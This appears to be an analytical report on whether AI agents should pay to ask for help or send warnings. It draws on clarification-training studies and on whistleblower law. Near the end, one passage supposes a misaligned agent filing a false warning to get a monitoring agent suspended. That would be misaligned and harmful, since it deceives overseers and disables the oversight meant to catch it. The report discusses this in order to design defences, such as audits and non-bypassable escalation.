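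An agent could stop asking for help altogether in the same way. If most questions in training aren't worth their penalty, it may never discover which ones would have helped. The experiment by Che and colleagues concerned declining, not asking, but one of You and colleagues' training runs looks like a mild version of this problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a single fixed waiting cost. Its regret, the points it lost compared with the best choice, fell by 51%, but the researchers found no price in the tested range at which it switched between asking and answering. It did well when the price of asking was high, and its regret rose when they moved the deduction from asking to answering alone. These results would be expected if the model had mostly learned not to ask.

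Training with many different prices did better, cutting regret by 59–87% across three models. But it also made the models less consistent: they became more likely to treat equally good offers differently, such as an expert who is right 95% of the time and charges 0.2 points and one who is right 80% of the time and charges 0.05.

One remedy is to penalise agents for failing to ask for clarification when they need it, as well as for asking when they don't. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify a year. The model gained 0.3 points for asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask or for asking when the question was clear. A separate reward measured how much the user's reply helped to predict the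 correct answer. Removing the 0.3-point rewards and penalties sharply reduced how often the model asked when it should have.

Related work on training models to use tools or call larger models takes a similar approach. *SAAS* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, penalises needless searches only when the final answer is correct and doesn't penalise necessary ones. *RelayLLM* (2026), which trains a small model to call a larger one, finds that rewarding the small model for succeeding alone prevents over-reliance. Its method also rewards the small model for seeking help on problems that prove unsolvable. All these methods rely on information during training about which requests were necessary, and a fee on a live platform doesn't provide that information.

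Che and colleagues propose taking the decision to escalate out of training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. The operator applies a confidence cut-off only when the model is in use. In their tests, this increased both the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy. The operator can also change the price without retraining and doesn't have to accept a cut-off chosen by a vendor that loses money on each hand-off.

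### Which requests disappear

Two research groups counted needed and needless requests separately, using questions annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. In Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, the prompt set a penalty of 0, 2 or 20 points for a clarifying question, on a 100-point accuracy scale. Training then taught the model to copy the conversations that scored best at each penalty.

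| Model and test | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Berant and colleagues, general knowledge, prompt only | 67% | 65% |
| The same after training | 40% | 26% |
| Berant and colleagues, financial tables, prompt only | 18% | 5% |
| The same after training | 43% | 21% |
| Li and colleagues, financial tables, prompt only | 33% | 41% |
| The same after training | 87% | 26% |

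In the general-knowledge test, training cut needless clarifying questions by about three-fifths and needed ones by about two-fifths. Answers to ambiguous questions still improved, partly because the model could also answer several interpretations at once and had learned to write better answers. On financial tables, training made the model ask more clarifying questions of both kinds. Labeling questions as clear or ambiguous only roughly identifies when the model needs to ask, because asking about a clear question sometimes helped and asking about an ambiguous one sometimes didn't.

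A model that asks about most ambiguous questions can also make many unnecessary requests. About 16% of the questions in Li and colleagues' financial dataset were ambiguous. At that rate, out of 1,000 questions, their trained model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

In the general-knowledge test, the trained model of Berant and colleagues asked less often as the cost rose, from 55% of the time when questions were free to 43% at a cost of 2 and 18% at a cost of 20. This decline doesn't mean that the model dropped the right requests. When the cost rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change in only 45% of the cases where the best action changed, and about half of the changes it did make were wrong.

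Limits on the number of questions have a similar problem. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) capped how many questions eight models could ask simulated customers. It measured the burden on the customer by counting the questions and adding a penalty for those that were hard to read or not worth asking.

| Limit per task | Fall in the customer's burden | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
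|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The total score understates the harm from the caps because questions contributed only about 14 of the 49 points that agents scored without a cap. A limit of one question removed half of that contribution. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents review each proposed question before sending it. When the agent kept a record of what the customer had already said, the review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed both kinds at similar rates. Agents may need better information about which questions are unnecessary more than a stronger reason to drop them. But in a shopping test, agents using this review uncovered slightly fewer of the customer's requirements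 than agents that asked equally often without it.

Counting both necessary and unnecessary requests doesn't fully separate better judgement from reluctance to ask. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, of which 20 need review. Before a charge is introduced, it asks about 16 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. Afterwards, it asks about 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80. A larger share of its requests are now necessary, but the agent may be no better at telling the cases apart and may just have dropped the requests it was least worried about.

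A fairer test would compare the agent with its earlier self at the same number of requests. Suppose the agent makes 28 requests under the charge, and 12 of them need review. The platform would then take the 28 decisions about which the earlier agent was least confident. If 12 of those also needed review, the charge has only made the agent ask less. If only eight did, the agent's judgement about when to ask has improved. The test requires rulings on a random sample of the agent's unaided answers. The platform should repeat it at several prices, including one so high that asking is never worthwhile. If the agent still asks at that price, it isn't responding to the charge.

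### Newer models

Some newer models ask less often when the stated price of a question rises, without special training. When Berant and colleagues raised the price from 0 to 20 points, Gemini 3 Flash went from asking 34% of the time to 22%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash still lost points by giving too many answers at once.

For the same burden on the customer, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions as any of the other six models in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On telecoms problems with no cap on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. A platform that set one limit for all agents would therefore restrict those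 whose questions were most useful.

Progress isn't uniform. A comparison of 46 models by You and colleagues, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, found widely different responses to the waiting cost. Sixteen of the models asked clearly more than half the time at a price that guaranteed a loss. The prices in all these experiments were points in a score or sentences in a prompt. None of the experiments gave a current model a budget of real money, let the budget run down over weeks of work and checked which requests the model stopped making.

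## Should a warning of harm or misconduct carry a fee?

Suppose an agent that buys food for a restaurant notices odd temperature readings from a supplier's truck. The restaurant has nothing on board, but other buyers do. There is a 5% chance that their food has spoiled, and if it has, a warning would save them $1,000. Checking the warning costs $20.

The check costs $20 and prevents $50 of losses on average, so it is worth making. But the restaurant gains nothing from it, so an agent that counts only its operator's money won't pay anything to send the warning. A $20 bond would discourage the warning almost as much as a $20 fee, because the warning is probably wrong and the restaurant would lose $19 on average.

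Even without a charge, the restaurant is better off if its agent stays silent when preparing the warning takes $1 of computing time.

### Paying for warnings

The platform could pay a reward for each warning that the reviewer upholds. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *s* the loss it would prevent, *c* the cost of review, *k* the cost of preparing the warning and *R* the reward. The agent sends the warning if *pR* ≥ *k*, and the warning is worth sending if *ps* ≥ *c* + *k*. The two conditions match when

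*R* = *ks* ÷ (*c* + *k*).

In the restaurant example, that is about $48. The agent then sends only warnings with at least a 2.1% chance of being right.

The cost of preparing a warning discourages agents from sending weak ones, so the same reward works less well if that cost falls. If a better agent can prepare the same warning for one cent, the right reward falls to about 50 cents. If the platform still pays $48, a warning is worth sending even when it has a 1 in 4,800 chance of being right. At those odds, the platform spends $20 on a review that prevents an average of 21 cents in losses.

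A bond could restore the screening, but only alongside a much larger reward. If the restaurant loses $20 when its warning is wrong and gains $980 when it is right, its average gain is $30, the same as everyone's combined gain from the review. The agent would then send any warning with at least a 2% chance of being right, so a charge doesn't always deter warnings. But the restaurant would lose its bond 19 times out of 20, and there is an 8% chance that 50 such warnings would all be wrong, costing it $1,000. A small operator might reasonably decide not to take part. The platform would also need to find $980 to reward each warning that prevented a loss.

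### The case against free warnings

Free warnings can do more harm than good. Suppose agents send 100 warnings, each about a possible $1,000 loss. Ten of them each have a 5% chance of being right, and the other 90 each have a 0.1% chance.

| What the platform does | Losses prevented on average | Cost of reviews | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges a fee and pays no reward, so no agent sends a warning | $0 | $0 | $0 |
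| Accepts warnings for free and reviews them all | $590 | $2,000 | −$1,410 |
| Accepts warnings for free and reviews only the ten stronger ones | $500 | $200 | $300 |
| Uses a ten-cent automated check that passes nine of the stronger warnings and nine of the weaker ones | $459 | $370 | $89 |

If the reviewer has to read every warning, a fee high enough to stop all agents from sending them is better than a free channel. A free channel is worth having only if the platform can sort the warnings with little effort, and the table's assumptions about the automated check may be too optimistic. The check would also be dangerous if it rejected kinds of warning it had not processed before.

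Operators may also report their rivals. If the platform suspends a seller as soon as someone accuses it, a competitor might gain $100 in extra sales from a warning it knows to be false. A $20 fee wouldn't deter that competitor, but it would stop the restaurant from sending its honest warning.

False alarms can also make reviewers stop taking warnings seriously. Even when warnings are as good as the restaurant's, 19 out of 20 are wrong, so a tired reviewer who dismisses them all will nearly always be right. If the reviewer acts on only one in five of the correct warnings, the average benefit of reviewing a warning falls from $50 to $10, which is less than the review costs.

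### Suing on the government's behalf

American law has had to deal with all of these problems. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of what the court recovers. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The reporter files the suit in secret and gives the government substantially all of the important evidence. The case stays sealed for at least 60 days.
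2. The government investigates and either takes over the case or leaves the reporter to pursue it.
3. If the case succeeds, the reporter normally receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the government took over and 25–30% if it did not. The defendant also pays the reporter's reasonable legal costs.
4. If the case fails, the reporter bears their own costs. The court may add the defendant's costs only if the government had declined the case and the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass.

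This is one-way fee-shifting with a narrow exception for abuse. Suppose a reporter could win $250,000 and each side spends $100,000 on lawyers. Suing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 29%, compared with 44% under a full loser-pays rule.

Even 29% is far above the 5% chance in the restaurant example. The reporter has to pay for a lawsuit, a heavy burden even without a special fee, so the Act is a better model for accusations with solid evidence than for early warnings.

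The sealed period also helps against malicious reports. The accused company doesn't have to respond until the court has unsealed the case and the reporter has served the complaint. Except in urgent danger, a platform could likewise keep a warning confidential and leave the accused seller's account open until someone has done an initial review. A competitor would then gain much less from a false accusation.

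The government may step in and seek dismissal of a whistleblower's suit that isn't worth its cost, even after first declining to join it, as Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. In that case, a federal appeals court in November 2026 upheld the dismissal of a suit about the conduct of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had argued that the claims lacked merit, would be expensive to litigate and conflicted with public-health policy. The last argument shows the danger of giving a platform the same power. The platform might close cases that embarrassed it, so someone independent should handle warnings about the platform itself.

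The Act's rewards have also faced a constitutional challenge. A Florida court ruled that private suits under the Act were unconstitutional, but an appeals court vacated that ruling on 1 September 2026, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026). Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* says that the appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided and that the case will probably go to the Supreme Court.

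### Tips to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs a programme closer to the restaurant's situation. Anyone can send the SEC a tip for free, without bringing a lawsuit. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can apply for an award of 10–30% of the money collected. In the year to September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards totalling more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

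The free channel attracts a lot of noise. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which roughly 12,000 came from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. A $20 fee would have cost them $240,000 in 2025 and might well have stopped them, but it would also have applied to the other 15,000 tips.

The SEC's main penalty for abuse applies to claims for awards. Under its rule as of August 2026 (eCFR, *Eligibility and forms*), the SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It can also bar someone who knowingly and wilfully makes false statements. The rule doesn't list sending many tips as a reason for a bar.

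The rule gives applicants plenty of room for mistakes. The SEC must warn them about each of their first three frivolous applications, and any they withdraw within 30 days don't count against them. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred five. It had earlier barred two people who ignored repeated warnings to stop filing applications unrelated to the cases in which they sought awards.

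An agent platform could adopt the same separation. Any agent could send a warning for free, but an operator that repeatedly demanded rewards for baseless warnings would lose the right to claim rewards. This would stop abuse by operators that want the money, but not by a rival that only wants to cause trouble.

### Rewards can also go wrong

An agent whose reward is a percentage of the loss it uncovers has a reason to let the loss grow. If the platform pays 10%, reporting a $1,000 error today earns $100, but waiting until it reaches $5,000 earns $500. The SEC can reduce a whistleblower award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. It reduced four others because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Under the False Claims Act, someone who planned the fraud can lose some of the reward, and someone convicted for their role in it gets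 nothing.

A thousand copies of an agent could also report the same error. The False Claims Act bars other private reporters from bringing a related suit based on the same facts while the first is pending, and it caps the reward at 10% when a case rests mainly on information already public. A platform could likewise pay only for the first report that adds something new.

These programmes pay rewards from money taken from wrongdoers, so they work poorly for warnings about accidents. The SEC describes someone whose information substantially advanced an investigation but who received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money. If the restaurant's agent prevents food poisoning, there may be no fine to fund a reward. The platform would need a separate fund, perhaps raised through a small charge on every sale, since all buyers benefit from the warnings.

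Retaliation can also make reporting expensive. Under the False Claims Act, people who lose their jobs for reporting are entitled to reinstatement and double back pay. An AI agent can't use such a remedy, but the company that supplies it could lose a client if the agent reports that client's misconduct. A contract could protect the supplier by forbidding the client to cancel because of a warning made in good faith.

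### Punishing bad faith and leaving honest mistakes alone

Both American programmes penalise abuse afterwards and avoid punishing people simply for being wrong. This suits warnings because people who abuse the channel, unlike honest reporters, usually know that their accusations are false.

But the penalty has to fall on reports made in bad faith. Suppose a competitor gains $100 from a false accusation and the platform can prove bad faith half the time. The penalty must be at least $200 to deter it. If the platform also wrongly finds bad faith in one of every 100 honest warnings that turn out to be mistaken, each warning costs the restaurant an average of $1.90 in penalties. The restaurant gains nothing by warning, so it would stay silent unless the platform paid it at least $38 for each correct warning. If the platform's error rate were one in ten, the reward would have to be at least $380.

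Courts keep such errors rare by making bad faith hard to prove. The Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, calls its test for a clearly frivolous suit stringent. Under this test, the result must be obvious or the arguments wholly without merit, according to a 2019 ruling that applied it (quoted by Alexi, a legal research service). To count as vexatious or harassing, a suit must have an improper purpose, such as annoying or embarrassing the defendant.

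Purpose is hard to establish even in people, so it helps that courts can also look at conduct. *USA ex rel Sorenson*, another federal ruling, applies the test used in civil rights cases, under which a reporter may also have to pay for continuing a claim after it clearly became groundless. The defendant had defeated all five claims but still had to meet this test to recover its costs.

### Could anyone prove bad faith in an AI agent?

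A false statement alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because a language model can invent a temperature reading without any plan to deceive. The agent's records are better evidence. If they show that it read a normal temperature but reported a dangerous one, the report was at least careless. If its operator had told it to find reasons to report a particular rival, the operator acted in bad faith, regardless of what the agent "believed".

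A pattern of reports can provide evidence when the instructions are missing. Suppose 5% of warnings of a certain kind are usually right. If an operator's agents send 20 such warnings about a rival, there is a 36% chance that all of them will be wrong through bad luck alone. If they send 200, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000, assuming the warnings are independent. Even if all 200 are wrong, the agents may just be poor at judging temperatures, so the platform should check whether they make the same mistakes about sellers who aren't rivals.

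A more direct test would be to run the agent again on the same evidence with the names changed. If it repeatedly reports the rival but not an unknown seller with identical readings, it is responding to something other than the danger. Every run needs the same model, instructions and memory, and the test needs several runs because an agent's answers can vary by chance.

An organisation can inspect its own agents' records and instructions, but a shared platform can do so only if operators agreed to it when they joined. In what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, which has no central authority, nobody may have the power to demand records or impose a penalty. A free warning channel is therefore easiest to protect inside one organisation and hardest on the open internet.

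The SEC's system of notices avoids much of this difficulty. The platform could explain why a warning was wrong and penalise the operator only if its agents kept repeating it without new evidence. The notice should go to the operator as well as the agent, since an agent that keeps no memory between tasks would have no record of the correction and could repeat the mistake.

An agent may also act against its operator's wishes. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI models to employees who misuse their access, and warns that a model may pursue a goal its organisation never intended. Such an agent might file a false warning to get a monitoring agent suspended. Fining an honest operator would be less useful than restricting the agent until the operator has found the cause. Meanwhile, the platform could still accept the agent's warnings if they came with evidence that someone else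 could check.

### Escalation that the agent doesn't control

Some warnings don't need to depend on the agent's willingness to send them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The person responsible for an agent sets out in advance what it may do, and separate software checks each proposed act that the rules cover. The software allows the act, refuses it, forwards it or escalates it to the responsible person. If that person approves, the software carries out exactly the act they saw.

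The agent can't create, suppress or avoid one of these escalations, so a fee can't deter it from asking for one. In the escrow dispute, for example, a rule could send every case with conflicting tracking numbers to a reviewer, whatever the two agents wanted.

But a fee could influence the person who writes the rules. Suppose a company must escalate every refund above $500, which happens 100 times a month, and pays $20 each time. If it raises the limit to $2,000 and only ten refunds a month exceed it, the company saves $1,800 a month in fees, and 90 fewer refunds are reviewed. The proposed system records how the rules were written, so an auditor could notice the change. Charging the company for each act the software checks would be safer, because raising the limit would then save it nothing.

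Blycha and colleagues would control floods of escalations without charging a fee. If an agent triggers too many, the system narrows what it may do or requires a second person's approval. This protects the reviewer, but the operator loses some of the agent's powers and so has another reason to write fewer triggers. The design is still a proposal, and its planned simulation has not yet been run. Blycha and colleagues accept that it can't ensure a person considers each escalation carefully.

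Written rules also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent whose pricing practice misleads customers even though the agent stays within its spending limit and deals only with approved companies. They suggest adding an automated check against a broader standard written in ordinary language, and later reviewing whatever that check misses.

Mandatory triggers are most useful for an agent's own risky acts, such as making large payments or deleting data. The restaurant's agent only notices the temperature of someone else's food, so a rule about the agent's purchases wouldn't trigger a report of the danger. The platform would still need a free channel for the agent to report it.
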